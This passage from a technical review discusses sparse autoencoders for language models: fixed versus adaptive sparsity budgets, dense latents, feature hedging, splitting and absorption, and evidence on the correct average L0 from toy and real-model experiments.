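Lubana and colleagues' own results suggest that the independence assumption does more harm than the fixed count. If the fixed count were the main problem, BatchTopK should do much better than Top-K, but on Gemma 2 2B its normalised error was only 0.003 to 0.005 lower on stories, web text and code. They also separated the slowly changing part of the activations from the rapidly changing part, and scored how closely each autoencoder's arrangement of a story's tokens matched that of each part, with 1 being a perfect match.

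| Representation | Slow part | Fast part |
|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| BatchTopK | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Temporal Feature Analysis, context part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Temporal Feature Analysis, novel part | 0.19 | 0.75 |

Top-K and BatchTopK have the same scores. Letting the number of active features vary from token to token didn't help the autoencoder capture slowly changing context, but giving it access to earlier tokens did.

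### Budgets below the local dimension

A budget that is too small leads to what Lubana and colleagues call support switching, where some nearby activations have different supports, or sets of active latents. Suppose that near some point, activations vary in $m$ independent directions, and the autoencoder may use only $K<m$ latents. A fixed set of $K$ latents can only produce points in a $K$-dimensional region, so it can't reconstruct all the nearby activations. If the error is nevertheless low, the autoencoder must be switching between sets.

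In a hypothetical example, activations lie in a plane and vary in both angle and length, and the dictionary has 36 directions spaced 10 degrees apart. With a budget of one, an activation at 4 degrees uses the latent at 0 degrees, and one at 6 degrees uses the latent at 10 degrees. The squared error is only about 0.5% of the squared length, but the two activations share no latent. With a budget of two, the latents at 0 and 10 degrees can reconstruct both activations exactly.

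The paper's main text also includes the case $K=m$, which the proof doesn't cover. The claim isn't always true in that case, since one latent is enough for points along a straight line. Low error is also not enough for the proof, because any reconstruction of one activation is nearly right for others close enough to it. Switching is therefore unavoidable only over patches that are large compared with the error.

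It is also hard to say when the condition holds in a language model, because the proposition concerns local dimension, while the estimate that rises with position is an effective rank over whole sets of texts. A curve that winds through 100 directions, for example, has a local dimension of 1 but may have an effective rank near 100, so the rising estimate doesn't show that later activations exceed the budget locally. Where they do exceed it, a larger fixed budget would also remove the cause, as an adaptive one would.

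Position in a text is a real case similar to the example in the plane. Chughtai and Lau (2024), in *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs*, found that an autoencoder represented position with several latents, most of them covering a range of positions. Neighbouring positions have very similar directions, and the sparsity penalty discourages giving each its own latent. As the text goes on, one set of latents replaces another, although position changes only gradually.

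### One concept can need many latents

Hindupur and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on concepts that differ in dimension. They generated five clusters of points in a 128-dimensional space, each standing for one concept. The clusters varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively, but had similar total variance. Top-K autoencoders explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's dimension, and reached this level on the 6-dimensional cluster at $k=8$. ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders used more latents on the higher-dimensional clusters and reached 80% on nearly all of them across the settings tested.

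A budget that exactly matched the dimensions of the five clusters would need an average of about 48 latents per point, while Top-K would need more than 126 on every point to reach 80% on all five. But these clusters are a hard case for a fixed budget, because each spreads its variance evenly over all its dimensions. When Stępień and colleagues varied the budget on Gemma 2 2B, 40 latents explained 86% of the variance and 160 explained 90%, so most of the variance there lies in relatively few directions.

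The experiment also shows that the number of latents a point needs can differ from the number of concepts it contains. Every point belongs to exactly one cluster and so contains one concept, yet the right number of latents ranges from 6 to 126. If an autoencoder adapts perfectly to these data, the number of latents it uses for a point reflects the dimension of the concept. Some concepts in real models also have more than one dimension. Besides the circle for days of the week, Hindupur and colleagues mention research in which refusal (declining a request) has several axes, including role-play and hypothetical stories.

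They found similar differences in two-layer transformers trained on strings from an artificial English grammar. When they grouped the activations by part of speech, the groups needed different numbers of directions to account for 99% of their variance, and Top-K needed a different $k$ for each group to bring its error below 5%. This is better evidence than the clusters, since nobody had chosen the dimensions in advance. But it has the same ambiguity as the rise with position, because a part of speech with many words will vary in more directions than one with few, even if the model represents the same number of things about each word.

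### Latents that stay active

Evidence from autoencoders supports the idea that activations carry information forward. Cagnetta and Acevedo used published autoencoders for five language models, including Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B, to measure how many consecutive tokens each latent stays active for. The median length increased with depth in all five models, though it tended to flatten or dip slightly in the last quarter of the layers.

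Latents that are often active will have long runs by chance. Shuffling the tokens' positions controls for this because it keeps each latent's frequency but destroys the order. The increase with depth mostly disappeared after shuffling, so it doesn't come from frequency alone. Removing a persistent latent's direction from the activations during one of its long runs reduced the similarity between tokens in the run by 3% to 13%, depending on the model and text. Removing a latent that was active at the start of the run but didn't persist changed the similarity by at most 0.7%.

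These runs conflict with the assumption that neighbouring tokens have independent latents. They also mean that summing L0 over a text counts the same information many times. A latent active for 30 tokens in a row adds 30 to the total, even if it represents one topic that the model inferred once.

The count can also be too low. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* found that after a latent activates in Pythia-160M or Gemma 2 2B, the model's later activations stay unusually well aligned with that latent's direction. This alignment lasted longer in real documents than in sequences of sentences taken from unrelated documents. Adding a contribution from previously active latents also reduced the standard autoencoder's reconstruction error on later tokens, but not when those latents came from the unrelated sentences. Some information from earlier tokens is therefore present in the activation but missing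 from the active latents, or represented too weakly by them.

The method proposed in that work gives each latent a memory. The latent's value $v$ on token $t$ is a weighted sum of all its activations $a$ so far:

$$v_t=(1-\lambda)\big(a_t+\lambda\,a_{t-1}+\lambda^2a_{t-2}+\dots\big).$$

Each latent has its own learned $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and a higher $\lambda$ makes old activations fade more slowly. After training, activations faded quickly for most latents and lasted much longer for a few. The budget of 20 latents per token applies only to new activations, so the total in memory can exceed 20. Reconstruction was still within the range of standard autoencoders when the decoder was restricted to 20 values per token.

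### Latents that are active on a large share of tokens

Some latents are active so often that they use part of the budget on almost every token. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. To test whether dense latents are a by-product of training, they took an autoencoder for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The new autoencoder learned very few dense latents, while removing the directions of an equal number of non-dense latents had no such effect. Dense latents therefore seem to come from something in the language model's activations.

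Sun and colleagues could explain less than half of them. The ones they identified include:

- latents that track position since the start of the text, paragraph or sentence
- latents in early layers that tend to be active on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs
- latents in middle layers that follow the current topic, and stand for different topics in different texts
- latents near the end of the model that promote next tokens beginning with a particular letter
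- latents that affect how confident the model's prediction is

Dense latents could take up roughly a fifth of the budget at layer 25 if the average L0 is 50. Sun and colleagues found 21 dense latents there that promote or suppress tokens by their first letter. These made up 20% of the layer's dense latents, so the total must be about 105. Each is active on over 10% of tokens, so together they account for more than 10 active latents on the average token. The last two layers have unusually many dense latents, so the share is probably smaller elsewhere.

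In GPT-2 small, the two position-tracking latents that Gao and colleagues found and a third dense latent together use about one place in the budget. The third, active on about 30% of tokens, is a good reason not to treat every active latent as a concept. It has a large value at the first position in the text and much smaller values elsewhere. Gao and colleagues could not interpret the small values, but think they are interference from the first-position direction. If so, this latent uses budget on nearly a third of tokens without representing anything there.

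Sun and colleagues found that dense latents also often come in pairs that point in opposite directions, in both Top-K and JumpReLU autoencoders. A latent can't have a negative value, so the autoencoder needs two latents to represent one quantity that can be positive or negative. Usually only one latent in the pair should be active on a given token.

If every token needed the same ten background latents, Top-K could cover them by raising its fixed budget, $k$, by ten. But most of the dense latents that Sun and colleagues describe are active on some tokens and inactive on others, so the number needed varies from token to token. For example, a latent for meaningful words adds one to the count for "lawyer" and none for "the".

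### Common phrases use fewer latents

Few studies examine how L0 on individual tokens varies with the type of token. *Tokenized SAEs* reports that the more common a short sequence of tokens is, the fewer latents are active on it and the lower its reconstruction error.

*Tokenized SAEs* attributes the low L0 of common phrases to memorisation by the autoencoder. These phrases appear so often in training that it is useful to give them latents of their own, just as a single latent can represent the unchanging start-of-text marker. A predictable word does tell the reader less than a surprising one, but memorisation would give a common phrase a low L0 even if the language model represented as many concepts on it as on a rare one. The lower reconstruction error on common phrases fits this explanation, since memorised sequences should need few latents and be reconstructed accurately.

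Researchers could separate the two explanations by retraining the autoencoder on text in which common and rare phrases appear equally often. If common phrases still activated fewer latents, the difference would more likely come from the language model.

Counts by position have a similar weakness. Chughtai and Lau describe a latent that should respond to arrows such as "->" but also activates on the fragment "leep" when it appears late in a text. If errors like this become more common later in a text, L0 will rise even where the number of concepts per token doesn't.

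## What happens when the average budget is wrong?

Anyone training a sparse autoencoder has to choose the average L0, whether or not tokens differ in how many concepts they carry. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that this choice is more than a trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, because there is a correct value and autoencoders trained well below it learn the wrong directions. Their main evidence comes from synthetic data, where they can calculate the true L0.

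### Five concepts and a budget of 1.8

The smallest model has five concepts with perpendicular directions in a 20-dimensional space. Each concept is present in 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. Concept A tends to occur with each of the other four, which are otherwise unrelated.

A BatchTopK autoencoder with an average L0 of 2 learned all five directions exactly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then lowered the average to 1.8 and started training from the correct directions, but training moved the latents away from them. When A tended to occur with the other four concepts, each of their latents acquired a positive component of A but no component of the other three. The component of A was negative if A tended to be absent when those concepts were present. There was no mixing without correlation, and it grew with the strength of the correlation and with the shortfall in L0. Below an L0 of 1.7, the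 latents barely resembled the concepts.

Negative correlations are common in language. For example, text about French poetry rarely mentions Harry Potter, so a latent for French poetry might include a small negative component of the Harry Potter direction. Steering a language model by adding that latent's direction to its activations would then affect both concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this helps explain why such steering has had disappointing results.

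A larger model had 50 concepts in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. When the autoencoder's L0 was set to 11, it again learned every concept. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of concepts, and the latents for common concepts were the worst. At an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures, but many were still correct.

### Why the wrong dictionary has the lower error

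The autoencoder trained at an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while one built from the 50 correct directions with the same budget had an error of 4.88. Training therefore reduced the error as intended, and the problem is the objective.

A worked example in the paper shows how this happens. Two concepts have perpendicular directions and strength 1, and only one latent can be active at a time. The first concept is present alone on 40% of inputs, both are present on another 40%, and neither is present on the remaining 20%, so the true L0 is 1.2.

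| Direction of the first latent | Error when the first concept is alone | Error when both are present | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first concept | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| A 60:40 mixture | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The correct latent is perfect on one kind of input and misses the second concept completely on the other. The mixture is somewhat wrong on both, which costs less because errors are squared. (The second latent stays fixed on the second concept here. If it could move to the sum of the two directions, the error would fall to zero, and one latent would still be a mixture.)

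Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove a version for Top-K with any number of concepts. Tilt latent $i$ slightly towards concept $j$, so that it points along $\mathbf{f}_i+\varepsilon\mathbf{f}_j$, rescaled to length one. On inputs where both concepts are present but only latent $i$ fits in the budget, the pair contributes an error of

$$\frac{(m_j-\varepsilon m_i)^2}{1+\varepsilon^2}\approx m_j^2-2\varepsilon\,m_i m_j .$$

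On inputs where concept $j$ is absent, or has its own active latent, the tilt adds error only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. Elsewhere, it reduces error in proportion to $\varepsilon$, so a small enough tilt always lowers the total error. The correct dictionary is therefore not a local minimum, which is why training moved away from it in the five-concept model.

This undermines a standard way of comparing autoencoders, which is to plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the design with the lower curve. In the 50-concept model, the correct dictionary has a higher error than the trained one whenever L0 is below 11, so researchers using this plot would reject a training method that found every concept. The problem may extend to the 2024 comparison of BatchTopK with Top-K, which used budgets of 16 to 64. If the correct L0 of those language models is much higher, some of BatchTopK's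 small advantage could come from mixing concepts more effectively.

### Feature hedging: too few latents in the dictionary

Taken literally, the proof always favours a positive tilt, because strengths are positive. But in the five-concept model, uncorrelated concepts didn't mix and negatively correlated ones mixed negatively. The mismatch probably arises because the proof leaves out the learned centre $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$.

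An earlier experiment shows the effect of the centre. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an autoencoder with a single latent on two independent concepts, the second present on 20% of inputs. The latent learned the first concept exactly, and the centre contained the second at a strength of 0.2, its average. Once the centre supplies the average, mixing another concept into a latent helps only if that concept is correlated with the latent's own, so that it is more or less common than usual when the latent is active.

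Chanin and colleagues then changed the relation between the two concepts and varied the strength of the L1 penalty:

| Relation between the concepts | Mixing in the latent | Effect of a stronger L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The second occurs only with the first | Positive | Doesn't help |
| Positively correlated | Positive | Can remove the mixing |
| Negatively correlated | Negative | Doesn't help |

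In the first case, the latent's component of the second concept was about a quarter of its component of the first, which is close to what minimising squared error predicts. Ignoring the centre, the best angle $\theta$ between the latent and the first concept satisfies $\tan 2\theta = 2P_{\text{both}}/P_{\text{alone}}$. The experiment used $P_{\text{both}} = 0.05$ and $P_{\text{alone}} = 0.20$, which gives a ratio of $\tan\theta \approx 0.24$.

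The penalty helps in the second case because a latent that mixes in a positively correlated concept also activates on inputs that contain only that concept, and these extra activations increase the penalty. In the other two cases, mixing causes no extra activations.

Feature hedging occurs when the dictionary has too few latents to give each concept its own, so latents mix concepts. *Sparse but Wrong* describes mixing that occurs when too few latents can be active, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat as a form of hedging. Both kinds of mixing come from the reconstruction error, whereas feature absorption comes from the pressure for sparsity. A larger dictionary worsens absorption but reduces hedging.

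To look for hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder, then continued training both it and a copy without the additions. If old latents had been hedging, they should lose the parts that the new latents now cover. Hedging degree measures how far the old decoder directions differ between the two copies along the new latents' directions, minus the same measurement along random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, it was highest in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer and still above zero at 65,536. They also added a single latent to a dictionary of 8,192, and it learned to respond to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new direction responded to "rel", the HTML attribute that such links use.

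L0 had only a minor effect on hedging degree, which captures only mixing that disappears when the dictionary grows. If a latent mixes concepts because too few latents can be active, adding 64 latents under the same budget may not change the mixing. The result therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with *Sparse but Wrong*.

### Starting too low is harder to repair

In the 50-concept model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also changed the budget during training. They started one autoencoder at an L0 of 20 and another at 2, moved both steadily to the correct value of 11 over the first 25,000 steps, and kept them there for the last 5,000. The autoencoder that started high learned the correct concepts, but the one that started low recovered only partly, and many of its latents were still wrong at the end.

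Their explanation is that a low budget rewards mixtures, so training settles into a local minimum that is hard to leave when the budget rises. A high budget creates no equivalent pressure. Training longer at the correct budget might have repaired more of the damage, but the result is still a reason to prefer schedules that start with many active latents, as Anthropic's revised JumpReLU method does.

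### Measuring mixing without knowing the concepts

For language models, whose true L0 is unknown, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs of mixing in the dictionary. If two latents both contain some of the same third concept, their directions overlap. With 30% components of that concept in each, their cosine similarity is $0.3\times0.3=0.09$, or $-0.09$ if one component is negative. Their metric averages the absolute overlap over all pairs of latents:

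$$c_{\text{dec}}=\frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\big|\cos(\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec},i},\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec},j})\big| ,$$

where $h$ is the number of latents. In the 50-concept model it reached its minimum at the true L0 of 11. JumpReLU autoencoders gave the same answer, and a wide range of penalty strengths left their L0 close to 11 without any target.

The correct L0 depends on the dictionary as well as the data. With 25 latents for the 50 concepts, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest near 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common concepts present. Hedging still occurred at that L0 because the other 25 concepts had no latents. A larger dictionary should therefore need a larger budget, and a correct L0 of 200 for one dictionary wouldn't mean that a typical token contains 200 concepts.

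The metric also relies on the model's own directions being nearly perpendicular. If a language model represents related concepts with similar directions, even a correct dictionary will have overlaps that $c_{\text{dec}}$ counts as mixing.

### A peak near 200 in two language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at many values of L0. On Llama, $c_{\text{dec}}$ had a clear minimum. On layer 5 of Gemma, it was nearly flat over a long range of L0 but rose sharply when L0 was low. In both models, the curve bent upward as L0 fell below about 200, and performance on more than 100 sparse probing tasks also peaked at about 200.

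The correct average budget, or L0, at layer 12 of Gemma is estimated at 200 to 250. Most public autoencoders listed on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring them, have an L0 below 100. Google recommends a middle range of 30 to 60 for its Gemma 3 autoencoders, though the correct L0 for that model could be different.

Where the curve is flat, the metric can rule out L0 values that are clearly too low but can't pick out the best one, and at high L0 it agrees less well with sparse probing. It also requires training a series of autoencoders. The paper recommends using the metric alongside other tests, and relying on it mainly where no labelled tests exist, as with models of biology or chemistry. Adjusting L0 automatically during training, by following $c_{\text{dec}}$ downwards from a high starting value, worked well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

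The agreement with sparse probing is strong evidence only if probing is a good test. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that this large set of probing tasks was the most reliable of the standard measures. When probing uses the five best latents for each task, an accuracy difference of 0.008 between two single runs is large enough to trust. With 16 latents per task, the number used for layer 12, the tasks were poor at separating similar autoencoders. When Chanin compared four variants of one design, each of three training seeds produced a different winner. The broad decline at low L0 is probably real, but the exact position of the peak is less certain.

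Reliable scores can also come from latents that match no concept. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze a BatchTopK autoencoder's decoder at random directions and trained only the other parameters. On a smaller set of probing tasks, at an L0 of 225, its best single latents reached an accuracy of 0.70, the same as those of a fully trained autoencoder. Among more than 70,000 latents, some will correlate with any label. The peak near 200 therefore shows where probing works best, but the evidence that the latents there are correct comes mostly from the toy models.

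### JumpReLU at high L0

At layer 12 of Gemma, JumpReLU and BatchTopK behaved similarly when L0 was low. At high L0, JumpReLU's $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose much less than BatchTopK's, and its sparse probing results were much better.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think JumpReLU's separate thresholds for each latent explain the difference. They measured how strongly each decoder direction in BatchTopK autoencoders lined up with ordinary activations. Directions that mix concepts should line up slightly with almost every activation, which spreads the values out around zero. The spread was wide at L0s of 10 and 2,000, and narrow at 200. At 750 the central peak was even narrower than at 200, but a second group of large values appeared. They suspect 750 is too high for some latents and too low for others. Separate thresholds can correct both errors, which a shared threshold can't do, and JumpReLU's thresholds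 did vary more as L0 rose.

This explanation is plausible but untested. BatchTopK can also treat latents differently, because each latent has its own encoder bias, and lowering that bias makes the shared threshold harder to reach. BatchTopK's biases did vary far more than JumpReLU's. But a bias is a poor substitute for a threshold, because lowering it also shrinks the latent's activations. JumpReLU has another advantage: training adjusts its thresholds and weights together, while BatchTopK's cutoff receives no gradient. Training JumpReLU with one shared threshold would separate the two explanations.

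### A correct average may not be enough

In the toy models of *Sparse but Wrong*, autoencoders with the correct L0 learned a correct dictionary. Other synthetic experiments are less encouraging. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained plain ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty on 256 concepts in 64 dimensions. Some concepts came in pairs, where the second occurred only with the first. The aim was to map the conditions under which autoencoders recover or merge such concepts.

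Across 200 autoencoders, at most 3.6% of the concepts, on average, had a latent of their own with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, yet reconstruction was almost perfect. Doubling the length of training at one setting changed nothing, and 3,300 more autoencoders trained with small batches gave the same result. Plascencia calls this a diffuse phase and concludes that low reconstruction error doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the concepts.

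The study is weak evidence against autoencoders with a well-chosen budget, because its L0 was far too high. The inputs contained 4 to 8 concepts on average, but the autoencoders used 75 to 123 active latents to reconstruct 64 numbers. The count includes every latent with a value above 0.00000001, so some of these latents contributed almost nothing. Low error is unsurprising at such a high L0, and *Sparse but Wrong* gives reason to expect degenerate solutions. Plascencia tested only this one design and leaves open whether the result extends to others.

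Korznikov and colleagues present a harder case, because they set the average correctly. Their data had 3,200 concepts in 100 dimensions, with 20 present on average. Each autoencoder had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20.

| Autoencoder | Concepts recovered, all equally common | Concepts recovered, a few common and most rare |
|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
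| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% |

The directions in this experiment overlap heavily. By a rough calculation, even an encoder that used the correct directions would typically score dozens of absent concepts higher than a present concept of average strength. The 50 concepts in the main experiment of *Sparse but Wrong* did not overlap. Language models presumably lie between these extremes, so a correct L0 is probably necessary but not sufficient for a correct dictionary.

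### A fixed budget at the correct average

Even when Top-K's $k$ equals the true average number of concepts per token, it is too low for tokens with many concepts and too high for tokens with few. Stępień and colleagues raise this objection to fixed budgets.

The proof in *Sparse but Wrong* gives some support to the first half of the objection. Under Top-K, the correct dictionary is not a minimum if some inputs contain more than $k$ concepts, whatever the average is. In the five-concept model, if we ignore correlations, 32% of inputs contain three or more concepts. Top-K with $k=2$ would leave out an average of 0.41 concepts per input, about twice the shortfall that was enough to cause mixing in BatchTopK with a budget of 1.8. This is an inference, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test Top-K, though they expect their BatchTopK results to carry over to it.

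The second half matters less in a model this simple, because when directions are perpendicular, absent concepts score zero and a spare place in the budget does no harm. In real dictionaries, the spare place may go to a latent that scores above zero only because of interference. Since a low budget damaged every latent and a high one left many intact, a designer who has to fix $k$ might do better to set it somewhat above the average.

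The experiment by Korznikov and colleagues comes closest to a direct test, and the fixed budget did better in it. With all concepts equally common, about 44% of inputs contained more than 20 concepts and 47% contained fewer. Top-K at $k=20$ still recovered almost all the concepts, while the methods that let the count vary recovered almost none. Korznikov and colleagues think the hard limit restricts the alternative solutions that training can find.

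But the concepts in this test occurred independently of one another, which removes the correlations that cause mixing. The counts also varied only moderately, with about 95% of inputs containing 12 to 29 concepts. The test shows that a fixed budget can tolerate that much variation when concepts are independent, and it makes it look less safe to infer Top-K's results from BatchTopK's.

Stępień and colleagues compared Top-K and BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, using a test of whether removing a few latents stops a classifier from relying on a misleading association. At budgets of 20, 40 and 80, the scores differed by at most 0.010. In Chanin's audit, differences on a version of the test that removes ten latents had to be about 0.03 to be reliable, so this comparison doesn't settle the matter either.

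*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides most of what a better test needs. It generates data from 16,384 known concepts with correlations, hierarchies and overlapping directions. Each input contains 34 of these concepts on average, but the number varies. BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed almost identically on this data at an L0 of 20 and 25. Raising L0 made latents detect more occurrences of their concepts but also activate more often when those concepts were absent. No autoencoder at any L0 from 15 to 45 achieved an F1 above about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for classifiers trained on labelled examples. The published comparison leaves out plain Top-K, although training one autoencoder on this data takes only 15 to 20 minutes on a single GPU.

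## Does a variable budget prevent feature absorption and splitting?

Even with a sensible average budget, an autoencoder can divide a general concept among its latents in awkward ways. In feature splitting, several narrower latents replace the general one. In feature absorption, the general latent remains but stays off on some tokens where its concept is present, because a more specific latent supplies the general concept's direction instead. Both can reduce the number of active latents without raising the reconstruction error. A budget that varies between tokens might seem to remove the need for this reduction, because a token with many concepts can use more latents.

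### Splitting and composition

Bricken and colleagues described splitting in 2023. One of their smaller dictionaries had a single latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three base64 latents: one for letters, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. Latents for mathematics in general similarly split into latents for particular kinds of mathematics.

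A larger dictionary can also contain latents for concepts that a smaller one lacks, such as individual chemical elements. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, distinguished these new latents from duplicates by adding latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the reconstruction error fell, the latent had added missing information, and if it rose, the latent had duplicated information already there and could replace its counterpart in the smaller dictionary instead. In GPT-2 small, latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller dictionary tended to be new.

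Swapping groups of old latents for their finer counterparts lowered both the error and the average L0. Splitting therefore uses more of the dictionary's latents but can reduce the number that are active. Leask and colleagues explain why using objects that each have one of three colours and one of three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and shape, needs two active latents per object, while a dictionary with nine, one for each combination, needs only one. The "blue square" latent combines two older latents rather than narrowing a single one.

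A meta-autoencoder is a second autoencoder trained on the decoder directions of the first to find latents that combine several concepts. One meta-autoencoder broke down a latent for "Einstein" into parts including scientist, Germany and famous person. These parts resembled latents in smaller dictionaries.

BatchTopK came out of this work. Leask and colleagues wanted only about four parts per direction, a sparsity at which JumpReLU performed poorly, and they didn't want to force the same number on every direction, as Top-K does. They introduced a variable budget to analyse composed latents, and never presented it as a way to prevent them.

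Splitting isn't necessarily a problem for someone reading the dictionary. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B had one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". Anyone interested in the letter regardless of case can use both. Absorption is harder to spot because the general latent appears to work.

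### The exception for "short"

Chanin and colleagues studied absorption using the first letters of words, where the correct label is always known. They gave the model a few words with their first letters, then a new word, and recorded the model's activation on the new word. They then trained a logistic regression classifier to predict the first letter from these activations, which gave them a direction for each letter.

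One autoencoder for layer 3 had a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. It was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short", where a second latent that responds to variants of "short" was active instead. The second latent's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the classifier's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the first latent's similarity. But its value on "short" was about five times the first latent's usual value, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

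Setting the "short" latent to zero made the model much less likely to answer "S". When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction before setting the latent to zero, there was no longer a significant effect. The model was evidently using the information about the letter, which had moved to a latent where nobody would look for it.

This autoencoder came from Gemma Scope, Google's collection of JumpReLU autoencoders for Gemma 2. The number of active latents varied from token to token, and absorption occurred in every autoencoder that Chanin and colleagues tested. A variable budget therefore doesn't prevent absorption, though it might affect how common it is.

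### Why absorption saves latents

The same study reproduced absorption with four concepts in perpendicular directions, each with strength 1 when present. One concept, the parent, was present on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When all four were independent, an autoencoder with an L1 penalty recovered them exactly. Chanin and colleagues then made one of the rarer concepts, the child, occur only with the parent, and changed nothing else. The parent's latent still had the right direction but switched off whenever the child was present. The child's latent pointed along the sum of the parent's and child's directions.

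Over 1,000 tokens, the parent is present on 250 and the child on 50 of those 250. Separate latents need 250 + 50 = 300 activations. With absorption, the parent's latent is active on 200 tokens and the child's on 50, for a total of 250 activations. The reconstruction is equally good in both cases, so absorption uses one fewer active latent on every token that contains the child.

Chanin and colleagues prove that an L1 penalty rewards even partial absorption. If the child's latent takes over a share $\delta$ of the parent's direction, the expected penalty from the two latents is

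$$p_{\text{both}}(2-\delta)+p_{\text{parent alone}},$$

which falls steadily as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1. With the probabilities above, it goes from 0.30 to 0.25. The proof lets the child's direction grow longer than one, which slightly exaggerates the saving. If its length stays at one, its value has to rise to $\sqrt{2}$, and the penalty falls only to 0.27.

A penalty on L0 ignores how strongly a latent is active, so absorption saves nothing until the parent's latent switches off completely. What the autoencoder gains at that point depends on the budget rule:

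- With JumpReLU, the objective falls by $\lambda$ for each latent saved.
- With BatchTopK, the 50 saved activations can go to whichever tokens in the batch benefit most.
- With Top-K, each saved activation stays on the token where it arose, so it helps only if $k$ had excluded something useful there.

In the earlier three-token example, freeing one place on any token under BatchTopK would let token C keep its score of 2.0, which reduces the squared error by 4. Under Top-K, freeing a place reduces the squared error by 0.09 on token A, 0.25 on token B and 9 on token C. A fixed budget therefore creates little incentive for absorption on simple tokens and more on crowded ones. Which rule encourages more absorption overall depends on where the child concepts occur, so this reasoning gives no general reason to expect an adaptive budget to reduce absorption.

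In a second synthetic experiment, a BatchTopK autoencoder with an average budget of 2 latents per input showed clear absorption. The data had twelve concepts, with the parent present on 40% of inputs, the child on 60% of those, and the other ten on 15% of inputs each. The true L0 was therefore 2.14, so the budget was slightly too small to represent every concept with a separate latent. Absorption lowers the average number of latents needed to 1.90, which fits the budget. The experiment doesn't show whether absorption would have persisted with a budget of 2.2.

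Perfect reconstruction also requires a constant ratio between the parent's and child's strengths, because one latent can represent the two in only one ratio. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary, its latent stayed weakly active, which corrected the difference. With both concepts at full strength, the latent's value was 0.22, compared with 1.00 when the parent was alone. When the parent's strength fell to 0.75, the latent switched off. A JumpReLU threshold above 0.22 would presumably make absorption complete at full strength too.

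### When children collapse into their parent

In the "short" example, a specific latent takes over a general concept. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, also use the term "absorption" for the reverse, where specific latents such as "apple", "banana" and "pear" collapse into a single shared direction for "fruit". They derive an exact condition for this collapse.

Suppose each child has the direction $\mathbf{v}+\alpha\mathbf{r}_i$, where $\mathbf{v}$ is the parent's direction, $\mathbf{r}_i$ is perpendicular to it and unique to that child, and $\alpha$ measures how distinctive the children are. If $n$ children are present together, there are two simple ways to encode them. One latent per child reconstructs the activation exactly and costs $\lambda n$. A single parent latent costs only $\lambda$ but leaves an error of $\alpha^2 n$. The parent latent is cheaper if $\lambda$ exceeds

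$$\lambda_c=\frac{\alpha^2 n}{n-1}.$$

With $\alpha^2=0.25$, the boundary is 0.50 for two children and about 0.31 for five. With only one child present, the parent latent is never the better choice, because it saves no activations and loses detail. This limits how far the result applies to single tokens. The word "apple", for example, names one fruit, although the activation may also carry information about other fruits mentioned earlier.

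The formula assumes that the penalty for activating a latent is the same for every token, as it is with an L0 penalty, but the penalty implied by Top-K differs between tokens. Top-K autoencoders trained on synthetic data still switched to the shared direction within one step of the predicted budget in 12 of 16 settings. The other four settings all had families of 16 children, and there the autoencoders kept a parent latent alongside latents for what distinguished the children.

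Evidence from a real language model is weaker. Zhang and colleagues used WordNet, a database of word relations, to find families of concepts in Pythia-160M. They preregistered a prediction that the boundary would correlate with their measure of collapse at −0.6 or below. The correlation was +0.41, which they traced largely to differences in family size. They then developed a new measure, which compares how closely the dictionary matches parent and child directions, and fixed it before testing it on unseen families. The correlations were −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11. This was a fair test of the new measure, but correlations with an estimated boundary don't show that the formula predicts when a real dictionary will collapse.

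Zhang and colleagues state that their theorem doesn't predict the kind of absorption seen with "short". Matryoshka autoencoders have less of that kind, but they can be more prone to the kind the theorem does predict, in which specific detail drops out. The boundary for that loss falls to $\alpha^2$ if the innermost dictionary contains the parent's direction.

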